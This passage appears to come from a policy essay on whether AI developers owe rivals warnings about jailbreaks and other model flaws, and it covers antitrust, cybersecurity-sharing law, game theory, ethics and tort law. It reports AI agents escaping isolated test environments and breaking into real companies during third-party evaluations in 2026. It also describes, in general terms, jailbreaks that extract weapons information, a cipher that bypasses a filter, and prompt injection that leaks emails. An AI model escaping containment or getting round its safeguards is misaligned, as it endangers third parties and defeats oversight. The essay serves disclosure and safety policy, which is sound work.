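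In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This doesn't prevent a company from suing the researcher. The policy also concerns security flaws, so a tester who gets a chatbot to explain nerve agents can't be certain it protects her.

Trade secret law hinders a private warning less than a public one. Suppose a cloud host knows confidential details of a rival's filters and notices a gap in them. It can tell the rival about the gap without exposing the secret, since the secret is the rival's own, but it could be sued for sending the same details to a newspaper. US law also allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering, although a contract can forbid it. It is unclear whether tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions would count as reverse engineering.

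### Antitrust law and the 2014 statement

A finder and an affected developer are often competitors, and courts are suspicious of private dealings between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing and dividing up a market, as illegal per se, regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

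Telling another developer about a jailbreak does not restrain trade if the message mentions no prices or launch dates and asks for nothing in return. But if the two companies then agreed to hold back their new models until both had fixed the flaw, a court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, which Felstead describes as a classic antitrust violation.

According to a commentary in ProMarket, the Justice Department takes the view that exchanging information can also be illegal by itself, even where nobody has explicitly fixed prices. The commentary criticises Project Glasswing, in which 40 large companies share technical data and best practices and have access to a powerful AI model that outsiders lack. This worry is reasonable for closed groups, but it applies less to a finder that writes directly to the affected developer, because nobody loses an opportunity when a rival learns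 about a flaw in its own product.

US authorities have dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity, where lawyers had been advising companies not to exchange information about hacking with competitors. On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure the companies. According to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, the agencies reasoned that information about threats is highly technical and very different from information about prices or output, and that sharing it reduces costs, which benefits consumers. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) adds that companies needed safeguards to limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information.

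This reasoning applies equally to jailbreaks, since a competitor learns nothing about prices from the wording of a prompt. But the statement only covers cybersecurity, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the agencies have issued no equivalent for AI. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Even a new statement would only describe how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law. It would not stop private companies from suing or protect anyone from claims under state law.

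It is hard to tell how much these risks deter warnings. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of collaboration. Meserole told Congress that Forum members had to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Yet in April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Evidently they found a way to do so when copying threatened their own businesses. Companies that want an exemption from antitrust law also have a reason to emphasise their fears, and neither Felstead nor Just Security cites a lawsuit against a developer for warning a competitor about a flaw. A laboratory therefore has good reason to have a lawyer review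 a warning before sending it, but little reason to withhold it altogether on antitrust grounds.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In December 2015, Congress gave companies firmer protection than the agencies' statement had. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act allows them to share a "cyber threat indicator" with each other for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law (*Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). The sender must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules (*Protection from liability*).

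The protection doesn't let companies fix prices or exchange customer lists, cost information or competitive plans. The Act also leaves contracts, terms of service and trade secret rights in force, so it wouldn't release the laboratory from a confidentiality promise it made to a customer. Nothing in the Act creates a duty to warn.

Whether the Act covers a flaw in an AI model depends on the flaw. A cyber threat indicator can be information about a way to defeat a security control. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes security controls as measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes a rival's AI agent send a user's emails to a stranger, the emails are no longer confidential, so a warning about this flaw should qualify. A warning about a flaw that lets outsiders steal the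 model's parameters should qualify too.

It is much more doubtful that the weapons jailbreak counts as a cybersecurity threat under the Act. The rival's computers keep working, nobody's data leaks, and the tester only reads an answer that the model sent to her own account. The safeguard she bypassed is meant to protect people from weapons, not to protect the computer system. A lawyer could argue that she damaged the software's integrity by making it do something its owner had forbidden. An opponent would reply that the Act's definition excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A jailbreak that makes a model write attack software falls in between, because a warning about it could help protect other people's computers.

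Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI laboratories, but he recommends that Congress settle the matter with an express exemption. Just Security, whose contributors advised on a bill to fill the gap, says the Act is about traditional cybersecurity and doesn't cover the new risks. Going by the Act's definitions, Just Security seems right about the weapons jailbreak, but its conclusion is too broad because it also excludes flaws that expose data.

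The Act may also expire soon. It was originally due to end on 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026. The renewal President Trump signed on 3 February applied retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but a company deciding whether to share something during a lapse could not have known that it would. A later stopgap law extended the Act to 11 December 2026. In November, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and that the Senate had not yet begun its debate.

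The bill that Just Security supports, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would fit the weapons jailbreak better. One senator and one representative from each party introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information about AI systems that help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, among other dangers. To rely on it, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address the danger. A company that also used its warning to find out when the rival's next model was coming could lose the protection.

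### Whether lost advantage can excuse silence

The laboratory's largest loss may be forgone revenue, which does not appear in its accounts. Suppose customers worth $20 million a year would switch from the rival to the laboratory if the jailbreak became public. If the laboratory warns the rival, the rival will repair its model and keep those customers.

This sum could determine whether the laboratory owes a warning. If a warning has a 30% chance of preventing a $50 million harm, it is worth $15 million, far more than a few weeks of staff time. But if the laboratory is allowed to count $20 million in lost sales as a cost, it never has to warn, even if it is certain of the flaw.

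Lost sales arguably count as a cost of warning a rival. Companies don't normally have to help their competitors. A laboratory that notices a rival's model writes poor French can keep quiet and sell a better one. Customers benefit when careful companies win business from careless ones, and a laboratory that has spent heavily on safety might reasonably complain that its warnings protect a rival that spent little. Sales also fund wages, so a manager who gives them up may be putting other people's jobs at risk.

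The argument against counting lost business as a cost of warning depends on where that business would have come from. For example, the owner of a swimming pool might notice that a broken drain at another pool in town could trap a child underwater. If a child drowned, families would move to his pool. He can't reasonably count losing those families as a cost of warning the other owner, because he would gain them only through a death he could have prevented. But if he had to close his pool for an afternoon to deliver the warning, the lost ticket sales would be a real cost.

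A useful test is whether the warning leaves the finder worse off than if the flaw had never existed. The laboratory would not have spent $21,000 on staff and legal advice if the rival had built its model properly, so that money counts. The $20 million doesn't count, because the laboratory would not have won those customers from a properly built model either. Revealing a valuable testing method would also count, but the laboratory should first see whether it can leave the method out of the warning.

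A laboratory that finds a flaw its rival didn't look for keeps most of the benefit of its investment in safety even after the flaw is repaired. It still has the better testers and the better record, which it can advertise, and it can claim credit for the discovery once the danger has passed. The laboratory could object that the test ignores this investment, but it isn't entitled to keep strangers in danger to make its lead look larger.

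Someone who accepts Singer's strong principle would reach a similar result for a different reason. They would count every consequence, including lost jobs at the laboratory. But the customers the laboratory fails to win stay with the rival, whose employees also need wages, so most of the $20 million cancels out for an impartial observer. The loss would seem decisive only to someone who gives the laboratory's money much more weight than the rival's.

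Losing a competitive advantage is therefore a poor reason for a developer to stay silent about a flaw that could cause serious harm, though it is a good reason not to help a rival fix ordinary weaknesses, such as a model's poor French.

Penalties for the laboratory's own conduct are harder to classify. If its tester created false accounts to copy the rival's model and found the jailbreak by chance, warning the rival could expose the laboratory to a lawsuit. That risk is real, but it should carry less weight than a penalty for honest testing, because the tester created it and the people the jailbreak endangers had no part in it. If the rival's terms forbid even honest safety tests, the rival has created the risk, and the laboratory can look for a safer way to warn it, such as through a neutral coordinator.

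### Warnings as free testing

A developer that expects its competitors to find and report its flaws has less reason to look for them. Suppose the developer would have to spend $60,000 to find a serious jailbreak, but would pay nothing to receive a report about it. It saves $60,000 by waiting, and a competitor pays for the work. If every developer reasoned this way, each would test less and more flaws would remain. So a general duty to warn could make models less safe, even if each warning did some good.

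The objection that warnings encourage rivals to test less is stronger against a regular practice than against a single message. A rival that has never received a warning from the laboratory can't have cut its testing in the hope of one. Relying on competitors is also risky, since attackers may find the jailbreak first. Even if the rival has deliberately neglected its testing, withholding the warning leaves people exposed to harm because of a choice they didn't make.

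A better response is to make warnings less of a bargain for the developer that receives them, for example by having it pay. If the rival had to pay $80,000 for each confirmed report, finding the jailbreak itself for $60,000 would be cheaper, and the laboratory would recover its costs. The payment has to come from a standing offer or an agreement made in advance, because a laboratory that refused to describe a weapons jailbreak until it was paid would be endangering strangers to get money.

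Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, in which only developers that contribute safety information receive it. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. Reciprocity is sensible for test questions, methods and general lessons, but not for a flaw that could get people killed, because refusing to tell a developer that never shares would leave its users and everyone else in danger. Whoever finds such a flaw can give that developer the information it needs to fix it and keep other useful information for developers that share.

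The finder can also publish its findings after a deadline. This gives the rival time to repair its model, but careless testing still damages the rival's reputation because it can't hide that someone else found the problem. If the details would help attackers, the finder can leave out the prompts and report only that it found a serious flaw and how long the repair took. Publication works less well when the rival's customers don't care about safety, and payment would then be a stronger incentive.

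### Making warnings cheaper

Many of these costs depend on arrangements that developers can change. The rival could offer a safe harbour, which is a rule or promise that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. It could promise not to sue, or close the accounts of, anyone who tests its models in good faith and reports privately. To help the laboratory, the promise would have to include competitors and allow safety tests that the rival's ordinary terms might forbid. It still wouldn't bind prosecutors or a customer whose confidential data the laboratory had disclosed. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that governments create safe harbours by regulation, modelled on existing ones in environmental and financial law.

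Even without a formal safe harbour, following an established procedure can help protect a developer that gives a warning. Cattell and colleagues note that in software security, coordinated disclosure protects people who report flaws because it shows their good faith. They propose an automated process to check whether a reported flaw can be reproduced, and an independent panel to settle disputes. Automated checks would save the chemist and the tester time, and the laboratory could take its case to the panel if the rival denied everything.

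Confidential channels reduce the risk of reprisals and of exposing secrets. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from reports that go to competitors, but concede that readers might guess it from the tests described. The Forum already gives its six members a channel with legal protections, but Just Security points out that SpaceXAI, startups and smaller developers aren't members. Sending the same warning is hardest for a small company, which may have no lawyer who knows antitrust law.

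According to the think tank FDD (2026), the Trump administration's plan of July 2025 included an information-sharing centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could tell each other and the government about emerging threats. The centre could help developers outside the Forum, but a laboratory that wants to warn only its rival might hesitate to use it because the warning would also reach the government.

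Standard forms save time for the tester, who knows what to write, and for the rival's engineers, who know where to look. A lawyer can approve a form once and then check only unusual reports. Suppose a form, a safe harbour and a regular contact reduced the cost of a full warning from $100,000 to $10,000. Suppose also that the laboratory is certain of the flaw, that a warning has a 30% chance of working, and that the laboratory gives its own money five times the usual weight. The smallest harm that requires a warning would then fall from about $1.7 million to about $170,000.

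When warnings take less time and money to give, the duty to give them covers more cases and is easier to fulfil, and developers have less reason to object to the expense. A laboratory that regularly tests its rivals' models knows it will eventually find something dangerous. If it could have agreed on a contact and a format for warnings beforehand but chose not to, it can't fairly use the resulting delay and legal fees as an excuse.

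## Whether a warning would help, and who else could give it

The duty of rescue doesn't require a warning that would change nothing, however easy it would be to give. A man on a beach who sees the lifeguard already swimming towards a drowning child has no need to shout. But a laboratory usually can't see what its rival is doing, so it has to guess whether a warning would help. People who would rather not send an awkward message are quick to decide that it would be pointless.

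### A developer that already knows

The rival may have found the weapons jailbreak months ago. OpenAI says it generally knew already about the weaknesses that Anthropic reported in 2025, but Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that beforehand. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival knows, and that a warning would be worth $15 million to the people at risk if the rival doesn't know. The warning is still worth $6 million on average, far more than it costs.

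Even a rival that already knows about the jailbreak may learn something from the report. If two teams have found it independently, attackers probably can too, which is a reason to fix it sooner. The laboratory's wording of the jailbreak may also get past a fix that stops the version the rival found.

The laboratory can first send a short message to describe the jailbreak in general terms and ask whether the rival knows about it. If the rival's engineers confirm that they are working on it and the laboratory has nothing to add, the laboratory has fulfilled its duty of rescue. A complaint that reached the rival's customer support is not enough, because support staff can't repair the model.

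### When nobody knows of a repair

A warning can help even when the rival's engineers don't know how to stop a jailbreak, because they can watch for accounts that use it, restrict the model's answers about biology, or withdraw the model until they find a fix.

People can often contain a danger before they understand it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in which AI agents had gone beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. The institute didn't need to know why the agents had strayed in order to stop the tests, isolate the machines and contain the activity. It did so within about an hour of noticing the activity, according to OpenAI (2026), whose model was one of those involved.

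The laboratory therefore still owes a private warning. It has more reason than usual to keep the details from everyone else, because attackers could use them for as long as the flaw remains. It should also distinguish a rival that can't reduce the danger from one that would rather not pay to do so. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can always switch it off, even if doing so is very expensive.

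### Open-weight models

Suppose the jailbreak works on an open-weight model that a hundred thousand people have downloaded. The developer can't repair or recall those copies, but it can publish a corrected version, stop offering the old one and avoid the same mistake in its next model. Companies that host the model can add filters. These steps would hinder an attacker who lacks the hardware to run the model, but not one who already has a copy on his own machine.

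A jailbreak may also matter less in an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing. It is more important to discover that the model has dangerous knowledge at all, and the best time to report that is before release. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to see whether a malicious user could reach what it calls High capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It invited outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. Reporting a serious problem at that stage could still have prevented the harm, while reporting it a month after release could only have reduced it.

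Government testers may not catch such problems first. Pardesi and Dey reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the Trump administration had told developers its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models. A laboratory that learns of a dangerous open-weight model before its release may therefore be the only outsider able to warn the developer. After release, the laboratory still has a duty to warn the developer if a corrected version, or filters added by whoever hosts the model, would reduce the danger enough to matter. Otherwise, it no longer has that duty, although people who have to prepare for an attack may still need to know.

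### Developers that ignore reports

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that, according to outside researchers, OpenAI had at first disregarded security reports they sent it. The reports concerned OpenAI's internal systems and products, not the behaviour of its models, and none of the researchers worked for a rival developer. But a developer could disregard a competitor's warning in the same way.

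According to the article, which DT Next reprinted, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. As Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems* explains, the researchers had been working under the safe harbour in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, so even that protection doesn't guarantee a friendly answer.

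Two months later, the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report stalled in the official programme until he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI then fixed the bug and paid the foundation $500.

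Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took any security reports seriously and had taken immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. Hacktron's case partly supports him. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reported that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours, so the company seems to have received the researchers badly rather than ignored them. Wardle's account is better evidence that a serious report can go unread, though it is one person's account of one report.

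Wardle got through to OpenAI because he had friends there. AI researchers move between companies, so a laboratory often has similar connections, and it should use them before giving up. If a rival has ignored earlier reports, another report is less likely to help, but a second email takes so little effort that even a small chance of success justifies sending it. If several reasonable attempts get no answer, the laboratory no longer has to warn the rival, though it may have to tell a government or the public.

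### When several laboratories find the same flaw

Suppose five laboratories have independently found the weapons jailbreak. One warning would be enough, so each may wait for another to send it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models it as a simple game.

Each of N laboratories gains b if the flaw is repaired and loses c, which is less than b, if it sends a warning. If at least one laboratory warns, they all gain b, but only those that warned lose c. Each laboratory would therefore prefer that another send the warning, but if none does, they all miss out on b.

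Let q be the probability that a given laboratory stays silent. A laboratory that warns gets b − c for certain. One that stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so on average it gets b(1 − q^(N−1)). In the symmetric equilibrium, every laboratory uses the same q and none can do better by changing its behaviour. This requires the two payoffs to be equal:

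b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

It follows that q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), the solution that Diekmann (1993) gives. The chance that all N laboratories stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results if a warning costs a fifth of what the repair is worth to each laboratory.

| Laboratories that know of the flaw | Chance that each one warns | Chance that nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
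| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the number of laboratories grows, the chance that nobody warns rises toward 20%, because each laboratory becomes so much less likely to warn that this outweighs the increase in potential warners. The laboratories also waste effort on duplicate warnings. With five laboratories, two or more send a warning 54% of the time, and exactly one does so only 33% of the time. Each laboratory's average payoff is b − c, the same as if it had warned for certain.

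These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the laboratories stand to lose and gain the same amounts, know how many of them have found the flaw, and decide without knowing what the others have done. Relaxing some of these assumptions doesn't remove the problem. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that a larger group is more likely to fail than a smaller one even if only one of the volunteers has to do the work. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) explains that when people can see what the others do, each has to decide how long to wait for someone else to go first. If laboratories wait in this way, the rival's model stays dangerous in the meantime.

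Real groups often do better than the equilibrium suggests. Experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It* notes that many large groups have overcome such problems. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of what AI companies would do, but they do show why a laboratory can't assume somebody will give a warning just because many others could.

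The benefit b also depends on what a laboratory cares about. A laboratory that cares only about its profits may gain nothing when a competitor fixes its model. In that case c is greater than b, and the laboratory stays silent even if nobody else knows of the flaw. A laboratory that gives serious weight to the lives at risk has a much larger b. If that brings c/b down to 0.02, the chance that all five laboratories stay silent falls from 13% to less than 1%.

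The game also has equilibria in which one particular laboratory warns and the rest rely on it. These equilibria avoid both silence and duplicated work, but as Diekmann points out, groups usually can't reach them without coordination. The laboratories could agree in advance that whichever laboratory first confirms a flaw will report it, although they would need a way to establish which was first.

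A named recipient at the rival makes this easier, because knowing whom to write to reduces c and the recipient can tell each laboratory whether anyone else has reported the flaw. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes reports of software flaws between the people who find them and the companies affected, can do the same for many developers at once. If the coordinator tells a laboratory that it has no earlier report, the laboratory knows it can't leave the warning to someone else. The laboratory also doesn't have to ask its competitors, which would spread knowledge of the jailbreak.

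Unless the laboratory has confirmation that someone else has warned the rival, it should assume that nobody has. A duplicate report would take an engineer at the rival a few minutes to handle, but the jailbreak would remain if the laboratory stayed silent and nobody else had reported it.

### Taking up the slack

Now suppose the laboratory knows that the other four have decided to say nothing. If it doesn't warn the rival, nobody will. But it may object that it shouldn't have to do everyone else's work.

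The philosopher Liam Murphy has given the best-known defence of this objection. In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), he argued that a duty to do good shouldn't become more demanding because other people are expected to neglect it. Each person must do only as much good as she would have to do if everyone complied. His later book, *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), treats doing good as a collective responsibility. The problem with utilitarianism, in his view, is that it requires those who comply to make up for those who don't, not that it is too demanding in general.

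Suppose the five laboratories all find the same ten serious flaws each year, and each warning costs $20,000. If they shared the work equally, each would send two warnings and spend $40,000. If the other four do nothing, the fifth has to spend $200,000 to report every flaw, or stop at its share and leave eight unreported. Murphy's principle seems to let it stop after two, whereas Singer would require it to send all ten.

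The principle is hard to accept in an emergency. If two children are drowning and one of the two adults on the bank walks away, the other has arguably done her share once she has pulled out one child. Few people would think she could leave the second to drown because the other adult ought to have saved him. *The limits of nonideal duties* defends Murphy by arguing that fair shares can ground duties to third parties at least as extensive as a duty to take up the slack. It adds that fair shares explain where those duties end, which defenders of taking up the slack tend not to explain.

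Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts part of each view. He argues that we must take up the slack, but that those who leave it to us wrong both the people they fail to help and the people who have to do their work for them. He calls this unfair treatment of the second group "burden dumping".

This seems right for warnings. The people whom the third flaw endangers have done nothing to the laboratory, so it has no complaint against them that could justify its silence. Its complaint is against the other four laboratories, and it could fairly ask them for $160,000 of the $200,000 it spent. But it should send the warnings first, because the people at risk shouldn't have to wait while five companies argue over money.

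The limit on reasonable sacrifice still applies, so a small laboratory that had already spent a large part of its budget on warnings could report only the most dangerous flaws. The philosophical dispute matters only to laboratories that have already done their share, because even under Murphy's principle, a laboratory that has sent no warnings this year has no excuse for withholding this one.

### The Irregular disclosures of 2026

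In July 2026, customers of Irregular learned that their models had broken into real companies during Irregular's tests. The fault lay in the test environment, which had internet access that the customers thought it lacked. The episode shows how a warning can reach organisations that the sender doesn't know are affected, though it isn't an example of a flaw in several developers' models.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting an unknown software weakness to reach the internet, and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's failure was different, but the disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had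 identified three incidents by the next day. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the internet access, and the two affected companies that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Meta also said it learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian account of a CNBC report. Irregular knew which other developers had used the same test, so Anthropic didn't have to work out whom else to warn. In volunteer's dilemma terms, Irregular was a natural coordinator.

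The public learned much more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other customers were affected. Google already knew it was affected, but confirmed this publicly only in September, about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure and after a report in The Wall Street Journal.

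The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary and said it had made sure the three affected companies knew. This is a reasonable defence with respect to those companies, since they could change their passwords without a public announcement. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its own report, out of respect for their processes.

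The separate announcements nevertheless made it hard for outsiders to see who knew what. Suppose another laboratory had found evidence in August that Gemini had broken into a company during a test. Because Google had said nothing in public, the laboratory couldn't have known that a warning was unnecessary and would have been right to send one. The delay also encouraged people to read the breaches as four developers losing control of their models. Constantin argues that the breaches, which all involved a single misconfigured test environment, were instead a problem with how companies manage their suppliers.

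Irregular concluded that organisations need clearer ways to share information about such problems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes letting companies that buy tests find out months later whether a newly discovered fault affected their own tests. A developer with such a contract wouldn't have to depend on another customer to search its records and issue a warning.

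## What the law requires

The hypothetical laboratory could probably keep the weapons jailbreak to itself without breaking any law. Courts in English-speaking countries don't generally require people to rescue strangers, and AI statutes mostly require developers to report on their own models. A few rules require one company to tell another about a flaw, but they apply to companies that sell or use a product containing the flaw, and the laboratory has only tested such a product.

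### No general duty to rescue

In 1957 Joseph Yania, who ran a strip mine in Pennsylvania, visited another mine operator, John Bigan. Bigan's land had a trench holding eight to ten feet of water. According to Yania's widow, Bigan goaded him into jumping in and then let him drown. The state's supreme court rejected her claim in *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). It accepted that Bigan had a moral duty to help, but held that he had no legal duty unless he was legally responsible for putting Yania in danger. The court found that he was not, because Yania was an adult who had chosen to jump.

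The laboratory has a better defence than Bigan, since it did nothing to encourage its rival to release a flawed model. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, also starts from the rule that realising someone needs help doesn't by itself create a duty to give it (section 314 of the second edition). Section 37 of the third edition keeps this rule for people who did not create the risk.

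Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, does apply to AI developers in other ways. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others through their own activities, and that a company owes this care to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk. If a terrorist used the jailbreak, the victims might have a case against the rival, which released the model, but they would need an exception to the *Yania* rule to sue the laboratory.

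A warning would also weaken the rival's defence. Courts tend to excuse a company that couldn't have foreseen misuse by others, and a rival that had read the laboratory's report would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse.

Some countries punish people who fail to help others in danger. Germany's criminal code (section 323c) allows up to a year in prison for failing to help in an accident, emergency or common danger when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected. France's criminal code (article 223-6) allows up to five years for failing to assist a person in peril, either directly or by calling for help, when this carries no risk. Both offences concern immediate danger, such as a car crash or a fire, so they are unlikely to cover a jailbreak that nobody has used. If a developer learned that someone was using the jailbreak to poison people, the duty might apply,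 but the developer could probably fulfil it by calling the police.

### Special relationships

The best-known American exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, had told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her, and he killed her. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and 17 that permit them to.

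Lior wants courts to consider a similar duty for AI companies towards their users and the people those users threaten. Her main example is a ChatGPT user in British Columbia whose account OpenAI suspended in June 2025. OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities because the conversations did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting that left nine people dead, including herself.

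Lior's proposal would probably not help someone suing the laboratory over the jailbreak, even if courts accepted it. A therapist has a relationship with the dangerous patient, and OpenAI had one with its user. The laboratory has no relationship with anyone who might use its rival's model in an attack, or with the people they might hurt. The other relationships that courts recognise, such as employer and employee or innkeeper and guest, involve some control or dependence, which is absent between two competitors.

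If one of the laboratory's own customers told its chatbot that he planned to use the jailbreak on the rival's model to make a nerve agent, Lior's duty could oblige the laboratory to act. Reasonable care might then include alerting the rival as well as the police. The duty would arise because the laboratory was dealing with a dangerous customer, so it would not arise if a tester had found the same jailbreak during routine work.

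### Having created the risk

A finder that helped create the danger is more likely to have a legal duty. Under section 39 of the third Restatement, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must use reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the conduct wasn't wrongful. Section 321 of the second Restatement has a similar rule.

For example, once the laboratory discovers that a simple cipher gets past the free filter a rival built into its product, reasonable care would seem to require at least telling the companies it knows are using the filter. The laboratory could reply that the rival chose to install the filter untested, and that a criminal, not the filter, caused any injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would hear claims against developers that fail to guard against foreseeable misuse, but expect states to differ, as they have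 over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

A cloud host that keeps selling access to a model after learning of a serious flaw has a weaker defence. Running the model is the host's own activity, so an injured person could argue that the ordinary duty of care applies and that *Yania* is irrelevant.

In any of these cases, the injured person would also have to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. If the rival needed two months to repair its model and the attack came after two weeks, a warning from the laboratory might not have prevented the harm. Victims may also not know that an AI model was involved.

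### Voluntary undertakings

Someone with no duty to help can take one on by starting to help. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground, damaging its cargo, after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but that once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

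Sections 323 and 324A of the second Restatement set out the rule for people who undertake to protect someone else, whether or not for payment. Section 323 concerns harm to the person who was supposed to receive the help. Section 324A concerns harm to third parties, so it fits the people at risk from a flawed model better. It makes the helper liable for physical harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care if at least one of these is true:

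- The failure increased the risk of harm.
- The helper had taken over a duty that the recipient of the help owed to the third party.
- The harm happened because the recipient or the third party relied on the help.

Sections 42 and 43 of the third edition carry these rules forward.

A laboratory that has never promised or given a warning has not undertaken to warn anyone. By contrast, a contractor that agrees to run all of a rival's safety tests has arguably taken over part of the rival's duty to the public, so if it found the weapons jailbreak and failed to report it, someone injured in an attack could rely on section 324A.

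It is less clear whether members of the Frontier Model Forum have a legal duty to warn one another. If one member cut its testing because another regularly reported flaws, the reliance condition might seem to be met. But the Forum calls its agreement voluntary, so a court might find that no member had undertaken to report every flaw. The injured person would also have to prove that the rival tested less because of the warnings, probably from internal documents that both companies would prefer to keep private. A court would want much clearer evidence of reliance than the moral argument requires.

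### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a statutory duty to warn another company. It regulates the security of "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The manufacturer must also fix the vulnerability and share the code or documentation for any fix it has written.

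This duty is broader in some ways than the duty of rescue, because it has no minimum severity and no exception for manufacturers that find reporting expensive. But the European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026 that adds some limits. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it so that they interpret the Act consistently. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers need not report a vulnerability if they can confirm that the component's maker already knows of it, or if nobody maintains the component anymore. A manufacturer that only suspects the maker knows must still report. Manufacturers should report through the maker's reporting channel if it has one.

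The duty to tell the component's maker begins on 11 December 2027, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes. A separate duty to tell the authorities began on 11 September 2026, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that has reliable evidence of a malicious attack through a vulnerability in its product must send ENISA and a national response team an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy.

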